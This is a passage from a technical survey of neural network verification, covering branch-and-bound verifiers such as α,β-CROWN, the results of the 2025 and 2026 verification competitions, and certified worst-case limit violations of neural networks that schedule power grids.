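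In general, the verifier keeps a list of pieces on which it has not yet proven the property. It computes a bound for each piece, removes the pieces where the bound proves the property, and splits the others in half. As the pieces shrink, more neurons can no longer switch, and the lines for the rest fit more closely. All pieces need the same simple arithmetic, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of them at once. MILP solvers make much less use of GPUs.

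The tutorial compares two rules for choosing which input's range to halve. The first chooses the widest range. The second multiplies the width of each range by the absolute value of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and chooses the range with the largest product. If the bound contains $3x_1+0.1x_2$ and the ranges of $x_1$ and $x_2$ have widths 1 and 5, the first rule halves the range of $x_2$, while the second halves the range of $x_1$ because its product is 3 and the other is 0.5. The second rule is usually better.

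Input splitting works well for problems with few inputs, such as many control engineering problems, where the inputs are the state of a physical system. It is poorly suited to a large power grid, because halving the range of each of 99 loads once would produce $2^{99}$ pieces.

### Splitting the neurons

β-CROWN splits on neurons instead, by assuming in one case that a neuron is inactive and in the other that it is active. These are the same two cases that a binary variable distinguishes in a MILP. The difficulty is that bound propagation works on a box of inputs, and the assumption usually cuts off a corner of the box instead of shortening one side.

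In the two-neuron example, assume that the second neuron is inactive. Then $f(x)=x$, and if the verifier still searches the whole range from 0 to 1, it gets a bound of 1. The assumption also requires $x\le0.5$, and β-CROWN uses this by adding a term with a multiplier $\beta\ge0$:

$$f(x)\;\le\;x+\beta\,(0.5-x).$$

The added term is never negative where the assumption holds, so the bound is valid for this case. With $\beta=1$, the bound equals 0.5 for every $x$. In the active case, $f(x)=1-x$ and the assumption requires $x\ge0.5$, so the verifier uses $1-x+\beta(x-0.5)$, which also equals 0.5 when $\beta=1$. The verifier uses gradient steps to find good multipliers and slopes together.

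β-CROWN takes a domain and a list of assumed neuron states, and returns an upper bound for that case. The bound is sound for any non-negative multipliers. Branch-and-bound with β-CROWN is also complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. There are finitely many neurons, and once the verifier has fixed all their states, the network is linear and the best multipliers give the exact maximum for the case. In the worst case it still has to examine every combination of states.

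The number of cases branch-and-bound needs depends heavily on which neuron it splits first. For $h$, splitting the first neuron is enough. If that neuron is inactive, $h$ cannot exceed 0. If it is active, a slope of $a=1$ for the second neuron gives $h(x)\le(x-0.25)-(x-0.75)=0.5$. Splitting the second neuron instead leaves a bound of 0.5625 when that neuron is inactive, unless the verifier also recomputes the first neuron's range under that assumption.

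Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to α,β-CROWN, tightens the ranges of hidden neurons during the search and removes parts of the domain that no longer matter. The developers say it can more than halve the problem size and running time when the tool verifies certain stability proofs for controllers, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN can also add inequalities that capture relationships between several neurons, which linear bounds on single neurons cannot express. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a MILP solver, using α-CROWN to supply the neuron ranges.

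### Splitting other nonlinear functions

Many networks contain functions other than ReLU, and the equations for alternating-current power flow contain sines, cosines and products of voltages. These functions also have linear bounds. Between 0 and $\pi$ the sine curve bends downwards, so a line joining two of its points lies below the curve between those points, and a tangent lies above it. Between $-\pi$ and 0 the joining line lies above the curve and the tangent lies below it. A product $xy$ over a rectangle has two standard planes that bound it from below and two that bound it from above.

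GenBaB extends branch-and-bound to such functions. The verifier picks one nonlinear operation, splits its input range at some point, and draws new bounding lines on each side. Bounds propagate as before and remain sound. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it exactly linear on both sides, but no number of splits does this for a smooth curve. For example, the line joining two points of $x^2$ whose inputs differ by $w$ lies up to $w^2/4$ above the curve, so each halving of the range reduces the gap to a quarter of its previous size.

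Repeated cuts can therefore bring the bound as close to the true maximum as the user likes. If the true maximum is strictly below the threshold, enough cuts will prove it, and if it is above, a counterexample exists. If it equals the threshold, the search may never end. GenBaB is complete except in this last case, which matters little to an engineer who can raise the tolerance slightly.

### Combining the steps

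Branch-and-bound takes the most computation, so α,β-CROWN runs less demanding steps first. It begins with projected gradient descent, which starts from many inputs, moves each one in the direction that brings the network closest to a violation, and puts it back in the domain if it has left. If this finds a counterexample, the tool stops. Otherwise it computes bounds without splitting, and starts to split only if these are too loose. It keeps looking for counterexamples in the smaller pieces until it proves or disproves the property or runs out of time.

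A certificate for a grid usually covers many limits, and the verifier must prove each one as a separate property. Some properties hold if any one of several conditions is met. For example, "if the load exceeds 90 MW, the line carries less than 50 MW" holds if either the load is at most 90 MW or the flow is below 50 MW. The verifier can prove such a property on a piece of the domain by using the bounds to establish either condition there, and different pieces can rely on different conditions.

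### From a verdict to a number

The two-neuron example shows how the binary search described earlier behaves. The search can start with a lower value of 0 and the interval bound of 0.6 as its upper value. Suppose the runs go as follows:

| Threshold tested | Verdict | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | proven | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | proven | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.075 | counterexample $x=0.48$, violation 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
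| 0.115 | timeout | 0.115 | 0.15 |
| 0.1325 | proven | 0.115 | 0.1325 |

After the third run, the search has proven that the worst case lies between 0.08 and 0.15. The fourth run times out, which raises the lower value to 0.115 even though the property is true. The final range, 0.115 to 0.1325, therefore excludes the true worst case of 0.1. The upper value is still a certified bound. To get a valid lower bound as well, an inspector has to record separately the largest violation found at an actual input, here 0.08.

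Each run at least halves the range, so seven runs would narrow a range of 0.6 to below 0.005. The late runs take the most time because loose bounds are enough to verify a threshold far above the true worst case, but verifying one just above it requires tight bounds on every piece.

A verifier can also bound a quantity without binary search, because the largest bound among the pieces of the domain is always a valid bound for the whole domain. α,β-CROWN can report such bounds directly or use them to optimise a quantity. The advantage of a fixed threshold is that the verifier can drop a piece as soon as its bound falls below the threshold, without tightening that bound further.

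### Results of the 2026 competition

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on the same problems. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 11 teams entered 13 tools, with Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University each submitting two. The organisers ran the tools on cloud computers of equal cost.

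The main track contained 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks classify images, sentences and malware, steer vehicles, estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts and predict power flows, among other tasks. They range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The time limits average about 140 seconds, so many of the unsolved instances might be solved with more time.

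α,β-CROWN won. It solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92.1%, followed by PyRAT with 79.4% and NeuralSAT with 78.2%. These shares leave out wrong answers, which cost a tool points. In a smaller track of six benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved all 245 instances.

PyRAT propagates zonotopes, symmetric shapes that record how neurons depend on common inputs. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers to record combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines several published techniques, including slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN, with its own branch-and-bound on a GPU. Vibecheck's result suggests that the published methods are now understood well enough for a small team with a coding agent to reproduce most of the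 leader's performance.

Konstantin Kaulen's entry, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, so its results give some idea of how much splitting contributes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as the winner. On the malware benchmark it proved 120 properties, compared with the winner's 121. On two benchmarks of large image classifiers it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 266. Some of this difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

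One easy benchmark raises the overall share of solved instances from 90.9% to 93.8%. Its 1,080 instances, which concern a small sentence classifier, make up almost a third of the track, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 199 come from six image-classification benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
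|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | image classification | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | image classification | 0.9–1.7 million | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| ViT | image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
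| ML4ACOPF | power flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | 63 of 69 | 68 of 69 |
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every instance for VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, but some of those instances allow only one pixel to change, so few neurons can switch between active and inactive. The ViT networks are about two thousand times smaller, but they are vision transformers, which multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and every pixel may change. The benchmark's designers also deliberately made the instances hard by removing images that a basic linear-bound method could already verify.

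Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, although it came tenth overall. That result needs independent confirmation. Kaulen and colleagues note that the designers had also removed most of the instances with counterexamples, so the benchmark may not reveal that a tool reports false proofs.

### Progress since 2025

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 16 benchmarks in its main track. α,β-CROWN won that year too, solving 2,575 of 2,699 instances (95.4%). Its share was lower in 2026 because the participating teams voted for a set of benchmarks that included harder ones. On the 16 benchmarks from the 2025 track, its share rose to 96.5% in 2026, mostly because of CIFAR-100. This comparison is approximate because the instances change from year to year. For example, the tool solved all 62 problems about the life of aircraft parts in both years, but it found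 23 counterexamples in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

Progress is therefore uneven, with a clear gain on CIFAR-100 and none on ViT. α,β-CROWN's lead over other tools also shrank. In 2025 the second-placed tool, NeuralSAT, solved 138 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, while in 2026 Vibecheck solved 56 fewer.

A 2026 benchmark by Kaulen measures where complete verification still fails. He trained six image classifiers with methods intended to make them easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% timed out, with rates ranging from 1.3% for the two best networks to 14.3% for the worst. For the competition, he selected 60 properties of varied difficulty, including 18 that had timed out, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. Kaulen argues that verification time is becoming a major bottleneck, since better training methods have limited value if nobody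 can establish the resulting guarantees in reasonable time.

The 68 solved instances on ML4ACOPF are the competition's most relevant evidence about power grids. The first part of each network predicts a solution to the power flow problem, and the second uses sines, cosines and squares to compute how far that solution violates the grid's limits. The domain is a neighbourhood of one load profile for which a legal solution exists. The designers adjusted its size and the permitted violation until a simple gradient search no longer found a counterexample. The tool's 62 proofs on this benchmark show that it can handle the equations of a realistic grid model, but each proof covers a far smaller range of loads than, for example, 60% to 100% of every load.

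## Worst-case violations found in neural networks that schedule power grids

A grid operator needs bounds that hold over the whole range of loads in which the grid runs, not just around a single load profile. Teams led from the Technical University of Denmark have computed such bounds, first for a simplified linear model of the grid and later for the full nonlinear model.

### What optimal power flow computes

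A power grid is a network of buses, the points where generators, loads and transmission lines connect. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest schedule that keeps every generator between its minimum and maximum output and every line within its limit. The operator can set the generators but not the line flows, because power divides among all paths according to their electrical properties.

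Take three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines, each with a limit of 80 MW. A cheap generator sits at bus 1, an expensive one at bus 2, and a load of $D$ MW at bus 3. Two thirds of the power sent from bus 1 to bus 3 takes the direct line and one third takes the detour through bus 2, which is twice as long. Power from bus 2 divides in the same way. If the cheap generator produces $g$ and the expensive one $D-g$, the line from bus 1 to bus 3 carries

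$$\tfrac23\,g+\tfrac13\,(D-g)=\frac{D+g}{3}.$$

The limit of 80 MW therefore requires $g\le 240-D$. Up to a load of 120 MW the cheap generator can serve everything. Beyond that, each extra megawatt of load forces it to produce one megawatt less, so for loads up to 160 MW the optimum is

$$g^\star(D)=D-2\max(0,\,D-120).$$

This formula has the same form as a small ReLU network. In the linear version of the problem, the optimal settings are always piecewise linear in the loads, so ReLU networks are a natural choice for imitating them. But training places the kinks only approximately. If a network puts the kink in this formula at 123 MW instead of 120 MW, the line carries 82 MW at every load from 123 to 160 MW, even though both generators stay within their limits.

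Engineers call the linear version DC optimal power flow. Despite the name, it describes an alternating-current grid, but it assumes that voltage magnitudes are constant and that each line's flow is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. The AC version drops these assumptions and includes reactive power, which oscillates between parts of the grid without doing useful work but still takes up line capacity and affects voltages. Power depends on products of voltages in this version, so the problem is nonlinear, and a solver may find only a locally best solution.

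Grid operators have to solve scheduling problems for many scenarios, and more often as wind and solar output varies. A trained network computes each solution with a few matrix multiplications. Giraud and colleagues measured speed-ups of 6,780 to 60,397 times over a conventional AC solver for networks that predict the whole state of the grid. Ordinary training brings predictions close to the optimum on average, but a prediction close to the optimum can still break a grid limit.

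### Worst cases on seven grids

Venzke and colleagues computed the first worst-case violations for networks of this kind, using the DC version and seven standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they drew 100,000 combinations of loads and solved them with conventional software. They then trained five of the 150-neuron networks described earlier on 80% of the results, tested them on the other 20%, and reported averages over the five. On the test data, the mean error in the generator settings was below 1% of the generators' ranges on every grid.

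The table compares the largest violation in the 100,000 samples with the worst case from the mixed-integer program, in MW.

| Grid | Total maximum load | Generator limits: samples | Generator limits: worst case | Line limits: samples | Line limits: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30-bus | 283 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39-bus | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
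| 57-bus | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118-bus | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162-bus | 7,239 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300-bus | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the largest line violation in the samples is 15.6 MW, while the worst case is 510.8 MW, about 33 times as much. The paper's abstract mentions differences of up to one order of magnitude, which understates the results in its table. The worst generator violation on the 118-bus grid is 23.5% of the total maximum load. On the 57-bus grid, the program found no load at which any line exceeds its limit.

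A rough calculation shows how 100,000 samples can miss so much. If the 99 loads of the 118-bus grid were equal in size and varied independently, the total load would average 80% of its maximum with a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points, so almost all the samples would fall between 75% and 85%. A day when every load is near its peak is inside the domain but far from anything in the data. Such days occur because cold weather or a heat wave raises most loads together, so Giraud and colleagues drew their loads with a correlation of 0.75.

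The worst violations also often occurred at or next to the slack bus, which has the one generator whose output the networks do not predict. That generator supplies whatever the total load requires after the others have been set, so it absorbs the sum of their errors. In 18 of the 35 trained networks, the worst generator violation occurred there, and in 24, the worst line violation was on a line connected to that bus.

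The schedules' costs did not reveal these violations. On the five smaller grids, the networks' schedules exceeded the optimal cost by at most 3.8% of the cost of serving the full load. On the 118-bus grid the maximum was 1.6%, although one generator setting could be wrong by 266% of the generator's range. The solver could not finish these comparisons within three hours for the 162-bus and 300-bus grids. The optimization programs for violations were much easier to solve, averaging 1.4 minutes on a laptop after 3.4 minutes spent tightening the neurons' bounds.

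### The neurons fixed from samples

These worst cases are exact only if none of the neurons that Venzke and colleagues fixed from samples can switch elsewhere in the domain.

A one-load example shows what can go wrong. Let a generator have a limit of 100 MW, let the load $d$ range from 60 to 100 MW, and let the network set

$$y(d)=d+3\max(0,\,d-99).$$

If the highest load in the data is 98 MW, the neuron is inactive on every sample. Fixing its binary variable at zero leaves the inequalities $z\le0$ and $z\ge d-99$, which cannot both hold for a load above 99 MW. The program therefore searches only loads up to 99 MW, finds a highest setting of 99 MW, and reports no violation. But at a load of 100 MW, the network outputs a setting of 103 MW.

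An implementation could also replace the neuron with the constant zero and keep all the loads. It would then compute $y(100)=100$ and again report no violation, this time because its function differs from the real network's. This method can also report a violation that is too high, so someone has to run the real network on the worst load to confirm it. The paper's inequalities imply the version that excludes loads, but its statement that the corresponding binary variables are eliminated fits both versions.

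In either version, the bound is guaranteed only for loads at which all the fixed neurons are in their recorded states. Other loads probably make up a tiny share of the domain. If a neuron switched out of its recorded state in more than 0.003% of the domain, 100,000 independent samples would reveal it with at least 95% probability. But the worst violations in this study occur at the edge of the domain, where there are almost no samples and where unseen switching is also most likely.

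Unseen switching would matter most for the 57-bus grid, where a violation at any excluded load would disprove the reported zero for the line limits. The paper reports no check that the fixed neurons cannot switch, but others can run one because the deposit *Supplementary Data and Code for "Learning Optimal Power Flow"* (2020) is public. The check is trivial for the first hidden layer, where each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the loads, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range. Later layers need at most two optimisations per neuron. The paper uses such optimisations to tighten the neurons' bounds, but it lists that step after the fixing. If the code follows the same order, those bounds also assume that the fixed neurons cannot switch.

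The paper cites *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) for the idea of fixing neurons. Xiao and colleagues count a neuron as stable only if bounds prove that it cannot switch for any allowed input. They also remove neurons on the basis of samples, but they remove them from the network itself and then verify the altered network, which is sound as long as the altered network is the one in use. For a digit classifier, this lowered test accuracy only slightly, from 98.99% to 98.94%, and cut the average solving time from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds. The same method could have been applied to the grid networks.

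### From the DC model to the AC model

Once researchers could measure the worst case, they tried to reduce it. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added the grid's equations to the training objective and reported smaller worst-case violations than with conventional networks. Their later *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2022) extended the approach to AC optimal power flow. Another group's *Physics-informed machine learning with optimization-based guarantees* (2024) bounded the worst-case predictions of networks that solve the AC power flow equations.

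The AC equations contain products of voltages, so the mixed-integer program becomes quadratic rather than linear, and solvers often cannot finish it. Giraud and colleagues therefore used α,β-CROWN in a study from October 2025, revised in 2026. They tested grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, again with loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. For each grid they trained the two kinds of network described earlier, a "power network" that outputs generator settings and a "voltage network" that outputs the voltage at every bus. They trained each kind once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty on the certified worst case.

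The penalty uses plain CROWN, which is fast and differentiable. At each training step, CROWN computes an upper bound on the violation of each limit over the whole domain, and the penalty is the average of these bounds. Gradient descent then lowers the bounds together with the ordinary prediction error. For the voltage networks the penalty starts in stages:

- For the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the data there is no worst-case penalty.
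- From then on, the penalty covers voltages and line currents.
- After pass 300 it also covers the generators' active and reactive power. These are products of voltages and currents, so their bounds are tighter once the voltages and currents have narrow ranges.

After training, the full α,β-CROWN verifier computed the final bounds on the original nonlinear equations.

Both tables below show the result of ordinary training, followed after the arrow by the result of training with the penalty. The figures are per unit, where one unit of voltage is the nominal voltage of the bus and one unit of power is usually 100 MW, or its reactive equivalent.

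| Voltage network | Active power | Reactive power | Voltage | Line flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus, largest in tests | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| 57-bus, certified | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
| 118-bus, largest in tests | 1.21 → 1.48 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| 118-bus, certified | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
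| 300-bus, largest in tests | 3.80 → 3.70 | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.13 → 0.36 |
| 300-bus, certified | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793-bus, largest in tests | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.39 → 0.54 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.08 |
| 793-bus, certified | 3,820 → 4.66 | 3,559 → 6.72 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

| Power network | Active power, certified | Generator voltage, certified | Reactive power, largest in tests | Line flow, largest in tests |
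|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 2.37 → 1.31 | 1.09 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| 118-bus | 6.06 → 1.14 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.11 → 0.13 |
| 300-bus | 29.73 → 16.50 | 2.33 → 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 1.20 → 1.77 |
| 793-bus | 38.86 → 4.11 | 2.83 → 0.09 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.51 → 0.47 |

(The certified line figures may not be on the same scale as the tested ones. The paper defines the certified violation as a difference of squared currents and gives no unit for it.)

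The certified bounds fell almost everywhere, often by a factor of ten or more. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53.0 to 0.35. On the 57-bus grid, the voltage network with the penalty provably respects every line limit. For the power networks, the bound on active power fell by 45% to 89%. (The paper's text says at least 55%, but the table gives about 45% for the 57-bus and 300-bus grids.)

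### Better networks or easier bounds

A certified bound on a network's worst-case violation can fall because the violation itself shrinks or because the verifier computes a tighter bound. Giraud and colleagues say they reduced worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude, but their tables show only that the certified bounds fell by that much.

The bound of 3,820 for the ordinary voltage network on the 793-bus grid corresponds to 382,000 MW, about 29 times the grid's total load. The largest violation in 5,000 tests was 0.75. The true worst case lies between 0.75 and 3,820, and nothing suggests that it is close to 3,820. The researchers attribute the large power bounds to loose relaxations and to their time limits of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones. If most runs of the binary search time out, the reported bound stays close to the search's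 starting value.

The voltage networks are also inherently hard to bound. The verifier computes currents by multiplying voltages by the lines' electrical constants, which can be 5,000 for a very short line. According to the paper, a voltage error of 0.01 then becomes a current error of about 50. Slack in the voltage bounds can grow in the same way.

With the penalty, the bound for active power on the 793-bus grid is 4.66, and the largest violation in the tests is 0.76, almost the same as without it. Across the four quantities and four grids, the largest test violation of the voltage networks rose in nine cases, fell in five and stayed the same in two. Proving that the worst case improved would require a violation of the ordinary network that exceeds the bound certified for the penalised network, and none of the sixteen comparisons includes one. The verifier may have found larger violations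 as counterexamples during the binary search, but the paper reports only the upper values. Publishing the largest counterexample for each network would take no further computation and might show whether the worst case improved.

In the DC results, the worst cases averaged 6.7 times the largest violation in the data. Applying that ratio to the ordinary 793-bus network gives a rough guess of 5 per unit for its worst case, close to the 4.66 certified for the penalised network. If so, the penalty might have changed the real worst case very little.

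Image classifiers give a clearer example of a certified figure improving when the model's behaviour does not. Xiao and colleagues sped up verification by training a classifier with a penalty on neurons that can switch on or off when the input changes slightly. In their hardest setting, the penalty raised the share of images that could be proved robust within two minutes from 7.09% to 20.27%. The share that withstood a strong simulated attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, which suggests that the classifier became less robust.

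Easier bounding is still useful because an operator can plan around a possible violation of 466 MW but not one of 382,000 MW, and only the certified figure covers the cases that tests miss. However, the penalty somewhat reduced accuracy. The voltages predicted by a voltage network imply a load at each bus, which may differ from the load the network received as input. On the 793-bus grid, the penalty lowered the average agreement between the two per load from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Training also took 28 hours instead of 20.

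This mismatch weakens the certificate. The verifier bounds the currents and voltages in the state that the network predicts. If that state serves different loads from the real ones, the real grid will settle into another state, with different line flows. Giraud and colleagues measured the mismatch on test data but did not certify it. The claim that they verified all operational constraints therefore holds for the limits on generators, voltages and lines, but not for the balance of power at each bus. The DC study avoids this problem because the slack generator makes up any difference and the line flows follow from the real loads.

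Because the penalty averages the violation bounds, it can also leave a few large violations. For the 118-bus voltage network, the certified violation was below 0.5% of capacity for more than 70% of the generator limits, but one generator could still exceed its limit by 10.83%. Penalizing the largest bound would address this directly, though it might make training less stable.

### Limits that depend on an external solver

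For the power networks, the verifier could not certify the generators' reactive power, the line flows or the voltages at buses without generators, all of which come from the external solver.

In tests, the power networks fail on those uncertified quantities. None of the four grids showed a violation of the active power limits in 5,000 test scenarios, but on three of them at least one line exceeded its limit. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line violation rose from 1.20 to 1.77 with the penalty, which covered only the generators. A certificate that lists only the generator limits would make such a network look safer than the tests do.

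The advantage of the power networks is that the external solver guarantees that generation matches the real loads whenever it finds a solution. An operator therefore has to choose between a state that balances but has uncertified line flows and one that has certified line flows but may not balance. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for certified bounds on the solver's result, which would make this choice unnecessary.

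### Certifying a smaller domain

Both studies found that the bound falls quickly when the domain shrinks. They raised the lower limit on each load and reduced the upper one by the same amount $\delta$:

$$(0.6+\delta)\,x^{\max}\ \le\ x\ \le\ (1-\delta)\,x^{\max}.$$

With $\delta=0.08$, the loads range from 68% to 92%. Venzke and colleagues report this experiment for three grids, and at this setting every worst-case figure fell to less than 20% of its original value. On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation dropped from 998 MW to less than 200 MW. They concluded that an engineer can reduce the worst case by training a network on a wider domain than the one in which it will operate.

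This is plausible, since a network has few examples near the edge of its training data. But they certified existing networks on smaller domains and did not train new ones on wider domains. Extending the range upwards is also difficult. They had excluded loads above 100% because optimal power flow often has no solution there, which leaves no correct answer to train on. An operator who accepts the smaller domain instead loses the guarantee above 92% of maximum load, when the grid is under the most strain. It is easy to check whether the current loads are inside the domain, so the operator could switch to a conventional solver when they are not, provided it is fast enough.

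Among the AC networks, shrinking the domain reduced nearly all the bounds of the power networks to almost zero, but large bounds remained for the voltage networks even on very small domains. Giraud and colleagues attribute these large bounds to the nonlinear equations and loose relaxations. The bounds may also partly reflect real violations, because the voltage networks for the 118-bus and 300-bus grids exceed active power limits by 1.48 and 3.70 in tests. At $\delta=0.2$ the domain is a single point, with every load at 80%, so running the network once would give the exact violation and show how much the bound overstates it.

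### A lower bound on load shedding

Besides breaking generator or line limits, a neural network can cause load shedding, which means leaving customers without power. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies neural networks that decide which lines to switch off when there is a danger of wildfire. Switching off a line prevents it from starting a fire but may cause load shedding. An exact solver needs more than 15 hours for this problem on a 118-bus grid, so a fast neural network is attractive.

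The goal was to find the inputs at which the network's decisions cause the most load shedding. The inputs were the loads (within 25% of their base values), the fire risk of each line and the weight given to fire risk. After each decision, a control room adjusts the generators to keep as much load supplied as possible. The problem is therefore to maximize, over the inputs, the minimum load shedding that the generator settings can achieve.

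Two steps make the problem tractable. The first replaces the AC equations with a relaxation that allows every real state of the grid and some impossible ones. The control room in the model therefore has more options than a real one and never has to shed more load. The second step uses the dual of the relaxed problem to rewrite the control room's minimum as a maximum. If the lines still in service can bring at most 30 MW to a town that needs 50 MW, then at least 20 MW goes unserved, however the generators run. Each feasible point of the dual problem similarly proves that some amount of shedding is unavoidable. A solver that finds only a local optimum therefore still gives a valid lower bound on the shedding.

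The study covered three grids and twelve networks, the largest of which had almost 10 million parameters. The main optimisation took about 30 seconds at most. It allows a line to be partly on, which is impossible in practice, so Chevalier and colleagues rounded each line to on or off and solved the relaxed problem again for the inputs they had found. For the largest network on the 118-bus grid, the unserved power was 38.68, compared with 27.22 for the worst of 100 random inputs. For the smallest network on the 24-bus grid, the figures were 20.79 and 5.76. The tables give no unit. If it is 100 MW, 38.68 means that about 3,900 MW goes unserved on the 118-bus grid, which has a base load of 4,242 MW.

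These results prove that the networks can cause at least this much load shedding. A local search may miss worse inputs, so the results give no upper bound and can justify rejecting a network but not approving one. Chevalier and colleagues leave upper bounds to future work. Beating 100 random samples is also a low standard for a problem with so many inputs.

The study also does not show how much of the load shedding is caused by the network's errors. An exact solver would also switch off lines and shed load when the fire risk is high and has a large weight. Solving the exact problem at the worst inputs would separate the shedding caused by the network's errors from the shedding that the situation requires. This seems feasible for the 14-bus and 24-bus grids, since the researchers had already solved many such problems to train the networks.

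### Clamping and repairing the output

If a network might order too much power from a generator, the simplest remedy is to cap the order at the generator's limit. Giraud and colleagues argue that this makes the remaining generator violations less serious, since operators control generator settings directly. They consider it more important to certify voltages and line flows, which follow from physics and can't simply be capped.

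But clamping one generator can push another past its limit. Suppose the load is 100 MW and the network sets a generator with a 60 MW limit to 70 MW. The slack generator, which has a 35 MW limit, supplies the remaining 30 MW. After clamping, it has to supply 40 MW, which is 5 MW over its limit. The DC study found about half of its worst generator violations at the slack bus, where clamping would leave supply and demand unequal. Clamping does nothing in the triangle example, because only the line exceeds its limit.

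A clamp does not stand in the way of verification. For a generator with limits $\ell$ and $u$, the clamped setting is

$$\ell+\max(0,\,y-\ell)-\max(0,\,y-u),$$

which amounts to two more ReLU neurons. An inspector can add these neurons to the network and certify the combination. The generators with clamps then respect their limits by construction, and the certificate has to cover only the slack generator, the lines and the voltages. This seems a better use of verification than bounding violations that a simple cap would prevent. Neither the DC study nor the AC study reports bounds for clamped networks.

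Repair replaces the neural network's schedule with a nearby one that respects every limit. In the triangle example with a load of 123 MW, it would reduce the cheap generator's output from 123 to 117 MW. For the DC version, repair is a small optimisation problem that standard solvers handle reliably if such a schedule exists. For the AC version, it is as nonlinear as the original scheduling problem, and the solver may fail.

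*Deep Learning Techniques for Solving Optimal Power Flow Problems* notes that a prediction may have little value on its own if it breaks the constraints. It describes two ways to use a neural network while still relying on a conventional solver. The solver can start from the network's prediction and compute the final schedule itself. Alternatively, the network can predict which limits will matter so that the solver has a smaller problem, but the operator must still check the limits that the network left out.

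The power networks of Giraud and colleagues are slower than the voltage networks because they call an external solver, though only to complete the grid's state and not to repair it. The power networks are 40 to 140 times faster than full optimisation, while the voltage networks are thousands of times faster. The difference matters little for a single schedule every few minutes, but a solver may be too slow when an operator wants to evaluate many thousands of scenarios.

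## What can be certified from queries alone

Every upper bound in the grid studies was computed from the network's weights, but an operator who rents a scheduling network on a vendor's server can only query it.

No number of such queries can rule out a large violation elsewhere in the domain. Take the two-neuron network $f$ again, with its output limit of 0.4 and tests at 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and add three more neurons:

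$$s(x)=100\,\bigl[\max(0,x-0.59)-2\max(0,x-0.6)+\max(0,x-0.61)\bigr].$$

This function is zero everywhere except between 0.59 and 0.61, where it rises to 1 and falls again. The enlarged network $f+s$ has the same outputs as $f$ at the four tested points, but its worst-case violation is 1 instead of 0.1. More tests can't rule out such a spike, because a narrower one fits between any two tested points, even if the inspector chooses each test after seeing the earlier outputs.

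An inspector who can only query a model has to assume something the model's answers cannot establish. One option is to assume that future inputs will come from the same probability distribution as the tests. Another is to assume a limit on how fast the model's output can change as its input changes.

### Bounding how often the model fails

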